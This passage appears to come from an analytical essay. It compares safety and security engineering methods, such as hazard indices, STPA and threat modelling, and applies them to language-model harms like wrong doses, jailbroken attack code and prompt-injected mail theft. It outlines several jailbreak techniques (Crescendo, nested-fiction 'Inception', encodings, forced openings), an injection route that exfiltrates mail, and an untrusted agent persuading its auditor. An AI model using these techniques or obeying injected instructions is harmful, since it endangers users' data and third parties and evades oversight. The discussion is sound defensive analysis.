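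To illustrate the method, Bloomfield and colleagues revised an outline safety case for a device such as a smart sensor or a medical infusion pump. The original claimed that the device would cope with future events but covered only benign ones, such as component failures, so they added malicious events. The claim that the delivered device matches the one evaluators tested became especially important, because someone might tamper with the device in the supply chain. They concluded that a significant portion of such a case must address security explicitly, sometimes with substantial changes to the design.

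For the braking command, the hazard is still sudden braking in traffic. The safety case claims that the brakes respond only to genuine commands, and the checksum tests support this claim for commands corrupted by faults but not for forged ones. The engineers therefore add authentication codes, and the safety case must now also claim that garages and suppliers will not leak the keys and that the codes will still be hard to forge when the car is fifteen years old. The engineers also have to revise their estimate of the chance that sudden braking will cause a crash, because an intruder can wait until the car reaches a junction, while a random fault may well occur on an empty road.

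The new safeguard could block a genuine emergency stop if a key is lost and the brake controller rejects every command that it cannot authenticate. Bloomfield and colleagues expect such conflicts between security controls and the reliability that safety requires, and they think compromises may be necessary. They also expect that it will be difficult to show that security risks are as low as reasonably practicable.

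Their statement that the hazards remain the same is too strong even for their own example. When they add confidentiality to the safety case, they refer to "new hazards", because leaked information about a product could help somebody attack it. But the basic method does not depend on a fixed list of hazards, and it is practical for organisations that already have a safety case. Britain's National Protective Security Authority has adopted it, and its *Security-informed safety* guidance describes a safety case that ignores the impact of security as "incomplete and unconvincing".

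### STPA-Sec

*Systems thinking for safety and security* (Young and Leveson, 2013) shifts the focus of security analysis from threats to the structure that let a system enter a vulnerable state. Its method, STPA-Sec, extends System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a hazard analysis method that treats accidents as failures of control. Analysts now also apply STPA to AI.

An STPA-Sec analysis begins with losses that the people responsible for a system consider unacceptable, whatever the cause. At a nuclear power station, a release of radioactivity would lead to one such loss. The analysts identify the dangerous or vulnerable states that could lead to the loss and draw a diagram of which people and machines control which others. They then look for unsafe commands. A command can be unsafe because a controller gives it, fails to give it, gives it at the wrong time, or continues it for too long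 or too short a time. The analysts consider what might cause each unsafe command, including deliberate causes, only after they have identified these commands.

In the braking example, the loss is death or injury on the road, and the dangerous state is the car slowing too sharply for the driver behind to avoid it. The planning computer controls the brake controller, which controls the brakes, while sensors report on the road ahead. A command to brake fully is unsafe if the road is clear. It is also unsafe for the computer to omit the command when a pedestrian steps out, send it late, or end it before the car has slowed enough.

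The analysts then list possible causes of braking on a clear road. A fault might corrupt the message, the software might misread a sign, or an intruder might forge the command. The intruder might also falsify the sensor data, so that the planning computer responds correctly to an obstacle that does not exist. One possible safeguard is to allow full braking only when a separate radar also detects an obstacle. This would stop both the corrupted command and the forged one, even if the intruder had stolen the authentication key. It would not stop someone who could also falsify the radar's readings, and a broken radar could prevent the car from braking for a real pedestrian. The analysts would have to examine the new arrangement in the same way.

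Engineers could choose either safeguard under either method, but security-informed safety exposes the weakness of the checksum because they re-examine the evidence they already rely on, while STPA-Sec more readily leads them to consider changing what the brake controller is allowed to do. The methods also differ in when analysts consider the attacker. In the eight-step risk assessment by Bloomfield and colleagues, they identify threat sources at the second step, whereas in STPA-Sec they consider deliberate causes only at the end.

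Considering intent late in the analysis is useful when nobody can establish it. In the 2026 break-ins, analysts could have listed the deletion of an outside company's records as an unacceptable loss without deciding what the model had intended. But analysts eventually need to know what an attacker wants, what he can do and which parts of the system he can reach. The original STPA has no procedure for finding this out, so an analyst who knows little about attacks could follow every step and still miss the falsified radar.

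### Harm from a machine that works normally

The attackers in these examples all make a machine do something it should not do. The reactor overheats, or the car brakes on a clear road. The user in output B changes much less. He talks his way past a refusal, and the model then writes the code he asked for through the same interface and by the same process as it does for any other programmer.

A comparable case would be an owner who orders his unaltered self-driving car to park across the entrance to a fire station. ISO 26262 does not apply, because nothing has malfunctioned. ISO 21448 excludes the case, because the owner intends harm. ISO/SAE 21434 does not apply either, because he has not compromised any cybersecurity property of the car. Carmakers can perhaps accept this gap, since he could have blocked the entrance with any vehicle, and the police can tow the car away. The gap is harder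 for an AI developer to accept if the user could not have written the attack code himself.

One objection is that a jailbreak does subvert a function, the refusal. In that respect B resembles the intruder who blocks the reactor's temperature readings. If the refusal counts as a safety function, IEC 61508's approach would at least require engineers to consider people who try to defeat it. But the comparison is limited, because the reactor's protection prevents overheating, which is dangerous whoever causes it and which no operator wants, while the refusal withholds something that the model can do and that other customers may legitimately need.

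The two joint methods fit B more easily than the standards do. Bloomfield and colleagues add a claim near the top of their revised safety case that the service does not facilitate attacks "on itself or others". They have in mind someone who exploits the device, but the wording would also cover a model that writes attack code on request. An STPA-Sec analyst could list damage to other people's computers as an unacceptable loss and treat the model's answer as the unsafe action. In either case, the engineers would be trying to keep a correct answer from reaching the wrong person. A model can't check what its user plans to do with the code in the way that a brake controller can check a suspicious command against a secret key or a radar reading.

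## Hazard analysis of what a language model says

An analyst who treats a harmful output as a hazard can rate it with a method that engineers developed for missiles and aircraft. Researchers who wanted to apply that method to language models started from *System Safety* (MIL-STD-882E, 2012), the US Department of Defense's standard for its own programmes and contractors. The method works well for the wrong drug dose (output A). For the attack code (output B), analysts can rate the severity but have difficulty rating the likelihood.

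### From a hazard to a risk index

The analysis starts from a description of the system, its intended use and the environment it will operate in. Analysts then list hazards, using records of past mishaps, what they know about the users, and experience with similar systems. They give each hazard a severity category, from 1 (catastrophic) to 4 (negligible), and a probability level. The Department of Defense offers these figures as an example:

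| Level | Probability of a mishap | In words, for a whole fleet |
|---|---|---|
| A. Frequent | At least 1 in 10 | Continuously experienced |
| B. Probable | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | Will occur frequently |
| C. Occasional | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | Will occur several times |
| D. Remote | 1 in 1,000,000 to 1 in 1,000 | Unlikely, but to be expected |
| E. Improbable | Below 1 in 1,000,000 | Unlikely, but possible |

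Level F is also available, for hazards that the designers have removed. The two ratings form a code, and a matrix turns the code into a risk level. For example, 1D is "serious" and 1E is "medium". Engineers then choose measures to reduce the risk, check that they work, and rate the hazard again. Someone with the proper authority has to accept the remaining risk before the system exposes anyone to it.

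The thresholds are less scientific than they look. McAllister and Turner's *Evolution of MIL-STD-882E* says a committee chose them. The scale jumps from one in a thousand to one in a million because it had too few levels to drop by a factor of ten each time. The lowest figure came from the munitions field, where it seemed "unapproachable". AcqNotes' *MIL-STD-882E System Safety* lists an amended edition of the standard from September 2023.

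A strict reading of the standard excludes B. The Department of Defense defines a hazard as a condition that could lead to a mishap, and a mishap as an event that causes *unintentional* death, injury or damage. Nobody intends the poisoning in A, but the user in B wants to damage other people's computers. Anyone who applies the method to misuse therefore has to drop "unintentional" from the definition first.

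### Severity categories for a code-writing model

In *A Hazard Analysis Framework for Code Synthesis Large Language Models* (2022), Khlaaf, Mishkin and colleagues at OpenAI analysed the hazards of Codex, an early model trained on public code. They assumed that outside users would reach it through a programming interface (API) or a coding assistant.

Researchers tested what Codex could do before they listed any hazards. This reverses the usual order, because a traditional assessment relies on engineers already knowing what a system can do and how it fails. Codex did fairly well with two or three variables that depended on one another and struggled with four or more. It never correctly wrote programs whose parts had to run at the same time and stay coordinated. Because they had little data on accidents, the researchers used these results to estimate likelihoods.

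The team also had to say what counted as a loss, and they named four kinds. *Direct harm* means that information from the model causes or contributes to a risk of injury, property damage, infringement of human rights and similar harms. *Incitement, manipulation or radicalisation* means that it leads somebody to hurt themselves or others, or to join extremists. *Discriminatory harm* affects groups of people. *Consequential error* means that people or institutions make damaging misjudgements because of it. A wrong answer about whom a celebrity is dating does not count. The new losses then went into the severity categories:

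| Category | Department of Defense | Khlaaf and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Catastrophic | Death, permanent total disability, irreversible significant environmental damage, or a loss of $10 million or more | Death, permanent total disability, direct harm, system loss, or irreversible significant environmental damage |
| 2. Critical | Permanent partial disability, three or more people in hospital, reversible significant environmental damage, or a loss of $1 million to $10 million | Permanent partial disability; injuries, incitement, manipulation, radicalisation or discriminatory harm that may put several people in hospital; consequential error for many people; or reversible significant environmental damage |
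| 3. Marginal (renamed "major") | Injury that costs working days, reversible moderate environmental damage, or a loss of $100,000 to $1 million | Injury or consequential error for a few people, or reversible moderate environmental damage |
| 4. Negligible (renamed "minor") | Injury that costs no working day, minimal environmental damage, or a loss under $100,000 | Injury or consequential error with no long-term harm, or minimal environmental damage |

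With these additions an analyst can rate a piece of text. Output A counts as a consequential error, and as direct harm if the user is poisoned. The self-harm content (output C) is close to one of the team's examples of direct harm, a model that encourages suicide in a therapy setting. But "direct harm" also covers abusive content that makes somebody suffer, so read literally, it puts a cruel message in the same category as a death. The adaptation also drops the dollar thresholds, which would have helped to rate output B. Khlaaf put asset losses back in her 2023 revision, but graded them only in words, from "negligible" to "significant".

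Khlaaf and colleagues attached a decision to each code:

| Risk index | Decision |
|---|---|
| 1A, 1B, 1C, 2A, 2B, 3A | Unacceptable: stop operations and fix at once |
| 1D, 2C, 2D, 3B, 3C | Undesirable: upper management accepts or rejects the risk |
| 1E, 2E, 3D, 3E, 4A, 4B | Acceptable after management review |
| 4C, 4D, 4E | Acceptable without review |

"A Hazard Analysis Framework for Code Synthesis Large Language Models" includes the hazard that Codex, given code with a bug in it, continues with more bugs, which can leave an application's users exposed to attack. The paper rates this hazard 2B, or unacceptable. With code-checking tools, further training and better documentation, the expected rating is 2C, which managers could accept.

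The team also analysed misuse, in which a state or political group could use the model to build weapons or aerospace systems more easily. They rated this hazard 1E because they judged that Codex could write only narrow, tightly specified pieces of code. They expected their proposed controls, such as limits on the number of requests, to lower the rating to 3E. This is odd, because limiting requests does not make a weapon less deadly. The likelihood was already at the lowest level, so only the severity rating could change.

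The 1E rating depended entirely on the model's weakness, and the team warned that the risk might grow as models improved. Four years later, models were breaking into real organisations during tests. An analyst who rates this hazard as unlikely today needs a different reason. The obvious one is that safeguards will stop the model from helping, but jailbreakers work to get around those safeguards.

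### A general model has no operating domain

Codex had one main use, unlike a general model. Khlaaf argued in 2023 that nobody can assess the risk of a general model as such, because it has too many possible applications, each with its own risks. Carmakers avoid this problem by stating an *operational design domain*, the conditions in which an automated system is designed to work properly. A car that is safe on a motorway in clear weather may be unsafe in a city or in snow. Aviation authorities likewise certify specific aircraft designs against specific requirements and have no procedure for a "generic" vehicle. Khlaaf argues that assessors should choose a use and assess the model for that, and considers it unproductive to assume that they must first evaluate it on every conceivable task.

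She also thought her earlier framework gave too little guidance on finding hazards, since its list of sources, such as "application" or "system design", was too general to search systematically. Her replacement describes the operating domain under five headings:

- application, such as human health, law or finance
- users and agents, including the people whose data the model learned from and the people who label it
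- vector, meaning the part of the system through which the harm arises, such as training data, source code or the user interface
- protected characteristics, such as age, disability or race
- assets, such as data, computing power, money and staff

Assessors ask what could go wrong in each combination. In one of Khlaaf's examples, the application is human health, the vector is training data and the protected characteristic is race. The hazard is that a skin-cancer classifier misses tumours because it was trained on too few images of darker skin. She rates this hazard 2B.

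This works well for A. An analyst can examine how often the assistant misstates doses of non-prescription medicines to adults, but can't say how dangerous it is in general. But the method takes a lot of work. Khlaaf's sample lists contain 17 applications and 19 protected characteristics, which make 323 pairs before anyone considers users, vectors or assets. A company that sells one assistant for every purpose would have to assess each use separately, as Khlaaf says it must, or withdraw the assistant from the uses it has not assessed.

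A stated domain helps less for B. The car's software can disable self-driving off the motorway, but the jailbreaker is trying to take the model outside its domain, and language is the only barrier. Khlaaf wants assessors to consider how a system can escape its limits, so they could list the escape as a hazard. Her sample list of users and agents doesn't include an attacker, although she invites assessors to extend it. She also leaves open how to estimate the likelihood of a harm. A model's design determines how it learns but not what it learns, so an engineer cannot work out a failure rate from the design.

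### Rating the wrong dose and the attack code

A developer can find a rate for A by testing. Suppose an assistant answers ten million dose questions a year, one answer in 2,000 states a wrong dose, and one in 50 of those wrong answers leads somebody to take a harmful amount. The chance of a poisoning is then 1/2,000 × 1/50, or 1 in 100,000 per question. That is "remote", and because an overdose can kill, the index is 1D, which means upper management has to decide whether to accept the risk.

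The same rate means 100 poisonings a year. In the wording for fleets, this "will occur frequently", which makes the index 1B and obliges the company to stop, so the choice of what to count can decide whether the product stays on sale. McAllister and Turner note that one edition of the military standard applied its figures to individual items, while the previous edition did not specify what they applied to. If a company reports only the rate per question, a popular assistant looks as safe as a rarely used one with the same rate.

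The developer can then look for ways to reduce the risk. The Department of Defense ranks these measures in much the same order as Guide 51, and says programmes should avoid relying on signs, procedures and training alone for catastrophic and critical hazards. A line telling users to consult a doctor would therefore not be enough. If the assistant instead checked each dose against the official leaflet and caught 19 out of 20 wrong doses, the rate would fall to 1 in 2 million, which counts as "improbable", and the number of poisonings would fall to five a year.

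B can go through the same columns:

| | A. Wrong drug dose | B. Attack code |
|---|---|---|
| Operating domain | Adults asking about non-prescription medicines | Programmers using a coding assistant |
| Hazard | The model states a false dose | The model writes working attack code on request |
| Trigger | A user takes the dose | A user gets past the refusal and runs the code |
| Severity | 1, because an overdose can kill | 1, because an attack on a hospital can kill |
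| Likelihood | 1 in 100,000 per question | Depends on how many people know a way past the refusal |
| Risk index | 1D | 1E, 1D or 1C in the examples below |
| Possible requirement | The assistant shall state no dose that differs from the leaflet | The assistant shall give no working attack code to an account the developer has not vetted |

The likelihood for A also depends on the users, since it would change if parents began asking about doses for children. But no user is searching for questions that the model gets wrong. A test on 20,000 typical questions should find about ten wrong doses, and that result remains a fair estimate as long as people ask similar questions.

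### One prompt in a million

Qi and colleagues argue that an attacker can trigger a one-in-a-million failure every time. Under such an attack, the probability used to calculate the risk index rises from one in a million to certainty.

Let *p* be the chance that an ordinary prompt makes the model produce attack code, and suppose *p* is just under one in a million. Let *f* be the share of all prompts that come from people who know a wording that always works. The overall rate is

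*r* = (1 − *f*) × *p* + *f*

| Share of prompts from people who know the wording | Overall rate | Risk index | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Just under 1 in 1,000,000 | 1E | Acceptable after management review |
| 1 in 10,000 | About 1 in 9,900 | 1D | Upper management decides |
| 1 in 500 | About 1 in 500 | 1C | Stop operations |

The model is the same in all three rows. Only the users differ, and they could change within a day if somebody posted the wording online. If the developer halved *p* in the middle row, the overall rate would fall only from about 101 in a million to about 100.5. Even these figures overstate the harm in the first row, because the accidental outputs go mostly to people who never wanted attack code and will not run it.

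Ordinary testing can easily miss a weakness that only one random prompt in a million triggers. A tester who sends a million random prompts has about a 37 per cent chance of never triggering it, and after three million the chance is still 5 per cent. These odds don't apply to an attacker, who adapts to each refusal instead of choosing prompts at random.

Qi and colleagues describe safety and security as two different mathematical problems. Safety training usually minimises an *average* loss over a fixed collection of forbidden requests, which stands in for what users will ask. Security is a *minimax* problem, in which the defender minimises the largest loss an opponent can cause. If the loss is 1 when the model produces attack code and 0 when it does not, the same model in this example has an average loss of about one in a million on ordinary prompts and a maximum loss of 1.

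The example is exaggerated, because many jailbreaks work only some of the time. Even so, somebody whose trick succeeds once in ten attempts has an 88 per cent chance of at least one success in twenty. A more serious objection is that *p* may still matter a little, because a rare failure could take longer to find. The developer can also make the search harder by banning accounts. But these factors affect how much effort an attack takes. To estimate its likelihood, the analyst also has to know how many people would make that effort, which a test of the model does not measure.

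### Treating the attack as certain

One reply is that safety analysts can assume somebody will get past the model's refusal and rate only what happens next, so they don't need to estimate anything about the attacker.

The military standard sets a precedent for rating software hazards without first estimating their likelihood. The Department of Defense accepts that the chance of a software function failing is "difficult at best" to determine and cannot come from historical data. For software, it instead combines severity with the degree of control the program has over hardware, from "autonomous" down to "no safety impact", to give a *criticality index* from 1 to 5. A chat assistant that only gives people information would probably count as "influential", the fourth of the five degrees of control. With catastrophic severity, this gives an index of 3, which requires analysis of the requirements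 and architecture as well as in-depth testing. An agent that could run attack code by itself, with nobody able to step in, would be closer to "autonomous" and get an index of 1. The developer would then have to analyse the design and the code too. Khlaaf doubts that this is possible for a trained model, since most techniques for establishing confidence in ordinary software do not apply to it.

Assuming the attack also means the analyst doesn't have to guess at motives, and it guards against the kind of optimism that produced the 1E rating for Codex. But if every hazard that involves an attacker counts as "frequent", a company could release a model only if the worst possible misuse were minor, because the codes 1A, 2A and 3A are all unacceptable in the decision table of Khlaaf and colleagues. Taken literally, this would rule out any assistant that can write serious code.

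The assumption also hides the benefit of imperfect safeguards. A filter that cut the number of successful attackers from a thousand to ten would leave the rating at 1A, so the company would find no reason in the analysis to install it. A and B would also no longer be comparable, because one rating would include a measured likelihood and the other an assumed one, and managers could not use the two codes to decide where to spend money.

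Much of the uncertainty would move to the severity rating. To judge the consequence of B, an analyst has to ask whether the user could have found similar code elsewhere, how many computers the code would work on, and how quickly their owners could repair them. Most of these questions are again about the attacker and his targets.

A compromise is to treat the attempt as certain but still estimate the later steps, such as whether the code works and whether monitoring catches the user before he runs it. The index could also be used to set how much work a developer must do. The military uses it this way for software, where a low number means more testing but does not by itself make a design unacceptable. That seems the more practical use of a worst-case rating, but it leaves the developer without a rule for when to release the model.

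It also leaves open who should accept the risk. In the military system, a representative of the users must formally agree before anyone accepts a serious or high risk. Khlaaf and colleagues give the decision to a company's upper management. The people whose computers are in danger in B are not users or managers, so they have no say under either arrangement.

### STPA and the controls around a model

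STPA, the method behind the STPA-Sec analysis of the braking car, starts with unacceptable losses and works back to the unsafe commands, or *control actions*, that could lead to them, and then to the causes of those commands. It does not rate likelihoods. It defines a hazard as a system state that will lead to a loss under "worst-case environmental conditions". An attacker who already knows what wording will make the model produce a harmful output can be one of those conditions.

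Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, applied the method to an AI agent that does research inside the company that built it. The company does not know whether it can trust the agent, and the loss he examined was the theft of the company's secret code. Other researchers had already sketched a safety case for this scenario. Mylius avoided the word "accident" so that the analysis could include deliberate misuse.

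His description of the system covers 14 entities, including the agent, a weaker model that checks its work, a human auditor and the team that can shut everything down. He listed six losses and considered 18 hazards, then took one loss and one hazard through the whole method. He asked STPA's usual questions about every control action, such as whether the team might shut the agent down too late.

He then looked for causes. A shutdown could come late if there is pressure to finish important research and security staff lack the authority to insist. The agent might persuade the auditor that suspicious work is harmless. A bug might stop a command from clearing the agent's memory, with no check to reveal the failure. Mylius concludes that the analysis made explicit several causes that the safety case would have to address to give more assurance. The human and organisational causes are probably the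 most useful, because a team that tests only the model will not discover that its security staff can be overruled.

This is modest evidence for the method. The earlier sketch was not meant to be complete, and the system was hypothetical. Mylius accepts that other systematic methods might find the same causes, and he did not run one for comparison. His best evidence on how much work the method takes comes from a pilot at Google, where two engineers worked part-time for five months on the reliability of a service. Fixing the defects they found would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. When he wrote, AI companies' safety frameworks mentioned expert workshops and internal discussions but described no systematic way of finding hazards.

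An analyst could apply the same questions to the safeguards around B. A filter might fail to block the attack code. It might also block a defender who needs the code to test a repair, which causes a different loss. A ban might come after the user has copied the code, or end while he still intends to use it. The ban might come late because the staff who review alerts work only in the daytime. The developer could fix that without knowing whether one user in a thousand or one in a million is an attacker. However, the analysis would not show whether adding a night shift would help more than improving the filter. Mylius defends qualitative judgement where data are sparse and the possible harm is severe, but somebody still has to decide which safeguard to improve first.

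The work is long and repetitive, and engineers have begun to give parts of it to language models. Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) warn in *Who Analyses the Analyser?* that such tools may cite safety standards that do not exist, or propose requirements nobody can test, such as "the system should be safe". An engineer who relies on an invented standard is in much the same position as the user who trusts a wrong dose. The team's own tool creates a blank entry for every combination of controller, action and type of error, so that the model cannot skip one. It also holds back the version for distribution until automatic checks find no errors or an engineer gives a written reason to override them. When the team applied STPA to the tool itself, one of the hazards was that somebody might steer the analysis by tampering with the description of a system, which is a prompt injection, as in the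 leaked mail (output D).

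## Threat modelling, and whether a safeguard is something to protect

Hazard analysis was hard to apply to the attack code (output B) because its likelihood depends on what an attacker wants and can do. Threat modelling covers those questions directly, and it suits the leaked mail (output D) well. The attacker in B is easy to describe, but specialists disagree about what he has damaged.

### Building a threat model

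Engineers first list the *assets*, the things worth protecting, and the property each asset has to keep. Qi and colleagues mention the integrity of training data, which someone could poison with false examples, and the confidentiality of any sensitive data a model has learned from.

The engineers then describe the attackers and their access. Vassilev and colleagues distinguish four kinds of access to a language model:

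- query access, which lets the attacker send prompts and read the answers
- resource control, which lets him change documents or web pages that the model will read
- training data control, which lets him add or alter some of the examples the model learns from
- model control, which lets him change the model's parameters, for instance because the developer has published them

Attackers also differ in what they know. A *white-box* attacker knows the model's parameters, while a *black-box* attacker sees only its answers. An attack developed on a public model may also work on a closed one, which makes this difference less important.

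Next, the engineers look for entry points, trace a route from each one to an asset, and then state which property the attack would violate. They should also say which attackers they have left out. *SoK* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of jailbreak research, excludes anyone who can fine-tune the model or write the opening words of its answer. A defence that does well in its tests could therefore still fail against someone who can do either.

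| Step | D. Leaked mail | B. Attack code |
|---|---|---|
| Asset | The user's mail | Disputed |
| Attacker | An outsider who wants to read the mail | The assistant's own user, who wants the code |
| Access | Resource control | Query access |
| Entry point | The text of a web page | The chat window |
| Route | The assistant reads the planted instruction, opens the mailbox and sends the mail out | The user rewords his request until the model answers |
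| Violation | Confidentiality | Disputed |

The column for D suggests some defences. The leak requires text from a stranger, access to private mail and a way to send it out, so engineers can stop the leak by removing any one of these. They could make the assistant ask the user before it writes to a new address, but they would also have to close other routes, such as the links in the Amazon Q case. Neither measure depends on the model recognising the planted instruction. Vassilev and colleagues recommend designing systems this way, on the assumption that a model with access to sensitive data may leak it.

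For B, availability and integrity are poor candidates, because the user has altered nothing and the next customer gets the same model as before. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (Wang and Luan, 2026) treats data and models as the two basic assets of machine learning, and groups jailbreaks with data poisoning and harmful fine-tuning as attacks that use data to compromise a model. But a jailbreak, unlike poisoning and fine-tuning, doesn't change the model's parameters.

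Confidentiality is a slightly better candidate, since the developer was withholding something and the user obtained it. But the ability to write such code is hardly a secret. The model learned it largely from public text, and the developer may be willing to sell it to professional security testers.

B most obviously endangers other people's computers. A hospital's security team would list its computers as assets in its own threat model, with this user as a possible attacker and the language model as one of his tools. That analysis would be ordinary, but the hospital cannot retrain the model or ban the user's account. The developer can do both, but the hospital's computers are not part of the developer's system.

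### The safeguard as an asset

Qi and colleagues suggest that the missing asset is the safeguard itself. Their argument has three premises:

1. The model's refusal to give certain kinds of help is a critical property of the system.
2. An adversary has broken that property.
3. When an adversary breaks a critical property of a system, its security has failed.

B is therefore a security failure even if the code does not run. This conclusion does not depend on anyone suffering harm, which Qi and colleagues treat as a matter of safety. They describe the attacks and defences around a safeguard as "a self-contained security game".

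Security researchers often reason in this way. In the earlier example, Alice protected her messages with an authentication code. If Eve could forge a valid code for even one meaningless message, cryptographers would consider the scheme broken. They would not wait for her to forge a harmful message, because they are judging the scheme and cannot know what people will use it for.

Xu and colleagues define a successful jailbreak along the same lines. Let *P* be a harmful request that the model *M* would normally refuse. The attacker applies some transformation *T*, such as wrapping the request in a story, and sends the result:

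*P′* = *T*(*P*), *R* = *M*(*P′*)

The jailbreak succeeds if Judge(*R*, *P*) = true, meaning that the response *R* fulfils the malicious intent of the original request *P*. The judge compares the response with *P* because *P′* may look like an innocent story. The definition doesn't include what happens afterwards, so the jailbreak is just as successful if the user in B deletes the code unread.

It is debatable whether refusal was a property of the system in the first place. Refusal training covers a limited range of inputs, and many jailbreaks work by using inputs outside that range, which Vassilev and colleagues call *mismatched generalisation*. A user might put the request into a rare language or an encoding such as base64, which the model learned to read in its general training but rarely or never encountered in its refusal training. Arguably, the safeguard never existed for those inputs.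 Other jailbreaks set the model's *competing objectives* against each other, for example by telling it to begin its answer with an enthusiastic agreement. That looks more like breaking a safeguard that was in place.

The distinction probably does not defeat the argument. Security engineers treat a missing password check as seriously as a faulty one, because the owner meant to keep strangers out in both cases. But if the owner's intention defines the property, the owner also decides what counts as a security failure. A company could train its assistant never to praise a competitor's products, and anyone who got it to praise one would have breached its security. Under this argument, that breach is in the same category as B, and the argument provides no reason to fix B first.

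The premise about an adversary is hard to apply to the self-harm content (output C). Vassilev and colleagues describe an attack called Crescendo, in which the attacker starts with harmless-looking prompts and works towards the forbidden content over many turns, adapting to each reply. A distressed user who keeps talking after a refusal may follow much the same path without intending to attack the system. The safeguard fails in his case too, but calling this a security failure requires treating him as an adversary.

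### When nobody is worse off

Many people will still hesitate to call something a security failure if it has no victim, as when somebody bypasses a model's safeguards for fun. A developer that fixed every such case as urgently as any other would have less time for the cases that matter.

The authentication example is only partly analogous to a jailbreak. A forged code for a meaningless message is alarming because the same forgery would work on an important one. A jailbreak may not carry over in this way. A wording that produces rude limericks may fail on requests for attack code if the developer has put an additional filter on cybersecurity, so somebody has to test the safeguard around attack code to know whether it is weak.

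There is some evidence that jailbreaks do carry over, as Vassilev and colleagues observe that the techniques are often common to different models and kinds of misuse. The critics' claim that jailbroken answers are impractical is also outdated. It was about the models of 2023 and 2024, and by 2026 models were breaking into real organisations during tests. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) write in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* that malicious actors are already abusing frontier models.

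A harmless jailbreak can be a useful warning. Its value depends on how likely the same technique is to work for a more dangerous request, and the safeguard's failure alone does not establish that. Some security specialists therefore want a standard severity score for jailbreaks, as Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* proposes.

### What a threat model leaves out

Khlaaf objects that threat modelling does not measure the harm a system does. This is clearest for the wrong drug dose (output A), which involves no attacker. A threat model of the assistant could therefore be complete and correct without mentioning the dose.

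In B, the threat model would cover the jailbreak and the broken refusal, but not whether the code works on hospital equipment or how many people an attack would affect. Qi and colleagues would probably accept this limit, since they want developers to pursue safety and security objectives together. The disagreement is mainly about whether threat modelling should be part of a larger safety assessment, as Khlaaf proposes, or be done separately alongside it.

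Khlaaf is also sceptical of bug bounties for AI harms, in which companies pay outsiders to report flaws. Some researchers had proposed that these programmes rank harmful behaviour with cybersecurity scoring schemes such as DREAD. Khlaaf replies that the scores are subjective and rate individual vulnerabilities, when the problem may lie in the design. For example, a company could pay for reports of fifty separate jailbreaks without anyone asking whether the assistant should write attack code for anonymous users.

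Khlaaf criticises AI "red teaming" partly because it does not measure a model's readiness to resist an adversary. That part of her criticism is now out of date. Xu and colleagues tested 13 attacks against 5 defences, and measured how consistently each attack works and whether it transfers between models. They criticise earlier tests for reporting only the attack success rate, because two attacks with similar rates may exploit different weaknesses and need different defences. Their tests come much closer to measuring security than the work Khlaaf had in mind.

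The rest of her criticism still applies, because a red team in cybersecurity also tests an organisation's staff. In Xu and colleagues' threat model, defenders can filter text, retrain the AI model or monitor its internal workings, but there are no staff who investigate an account and close it. A developer could do well on such a benchmark and still take a week to notice the user in B. Calling the benchmark a red-team exercise would give the false sense of assurance that Khlaaf warns about.

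### Jailbreaks as vulnerabilities

Security institutions have had to decide whether to list jailbreaks alongside ordinary software flaws, and they have come to different conclusions.

NIST's taxonomy comes closest to Qi and colleagues' position. Vassilev and colleagues add "misuse enablement" to the traditional attacker goals, so they can classify B as an attack without having to find a loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability. They include it because, although restrictions vary from model to model, the techniques for getting round them are similar enough to classify without specifying which misuse a developer wants to prevent. This is a good reason for security researchers to study jailbreaks, but it does not show that every jailbreak is a security failure, and the taxonomy does not depend on that claim.

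They could perhaps have put jailbreaks under integrity. They define an integrity violation as an attack that makes a system perform against its intended objectives and serve the attacker's, which describes B fairly well. But they associate such violations with attackers who exploit the trust that users place in a system. In B the attacker is the user, and only he relies on the answer. Putting jailbreaks under a separate goal keeps this difference visible.

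It also refers to restrictions imposed by the system's owner, which works for a hosted chat service but less well for a model that people can download. Vassilev and colleagues list fine-tuning that removes refusals as an attack. A person who does this on his own computer controls that copy of the system, so it is harder to say whose security he has breached, although the attack code is just as dangerous.

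Zafran's *No CVE, No Problem* notes that MITRE, an American research organisation, maintains ATLAS, a catalogue of the tactics and techniques people use against AI. Such a catalogue can record how an attack works without establishing which asset it violates.

The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), which publishes notes on software vulnerabilities with US government funding, has treated jailbreaks as vulnerabilities. CERT/CC's *ChatGPT-4o contains security bypass vulnerability through time and search functions* (2025) describes a "jailbreak vulnerability" in which the user gets past the safeguards by setting the conversation in a particular historical period. The developer also counted jailbreaks among "exploits" in its reply, which Cullen recorded for CERT/CC.

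Three months later, CERT/CC published *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025). In the first jailbreak, "Inception", the user asks the model to imagine a fictional scenario and then a second scenario inside it, where the safeguards do not apply. In the second, the user asks how the model should *not* answer a request, then alternates between forbidden questions and normal ones. CERT/CC listed eight affected services for the first and seven for the second, including ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Almost exactly the same wording worked on all of them.

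CERT/CC considered the jailbreaks "of low severity on their own", but thought their systemic nature made an attack more likely. This partly answers the worry about harmless breaks. One useless recipe from one assistant matters little, but a prompt that works on eight competing products indicates a weakness in how the industry builds safeguards. It also lets an attacker banned by one company use the same prompt on another company's product.

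DeepSeek, the Chinese developer of one of the eight services, disagreed with the classification. The example it received apparently showed the model revealing its system prompt and internal parameters. DeepSeek applied the confidentiality test and found no violation, because it concluded that the model had made these up and no information had leaked. It called the issue a traditional jailbreak "rather than an architectural-level vulnerability". CERT/CC's vendor table lists DeepSeek as "Not Affected" by Inception, although the description above it names DeepSeek among the affected services.

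### Who gets a CVE number

The international CVE Program (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) gives publicly known software flaws identification numbers, so that everyone can refer to a flaw by the same name. Authorised organisations, many of them software suppliers, assign the numbers. Their current instructions are in the program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), which took effect on 25 August 2026.

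D fits these rules easily. GCVE's *CWE-1427* lists a similar real case, CVE-2024-3303, in the software-development platform GitLab. An attacker could use prompt injection to extract the contents of a private issue (an item in a project's list of tasks and bugs). The vulnerability listing identifies the affected versions, so a customer can tell whether to update.

For B, the attack code itself cannot qualify as a vulnerability, because the CVE Program excludes general-purpose malicious code. Only the weakness that let the user obtain the code could qualify. The program defines a vulnerability partly by its effect on confidentiality, integrity or availability, but also as conditions that allow "the violation of an explicit or implicit security policy". A jailbreak might qualify under the second part if a ban on writing attack code counts as a security policy.

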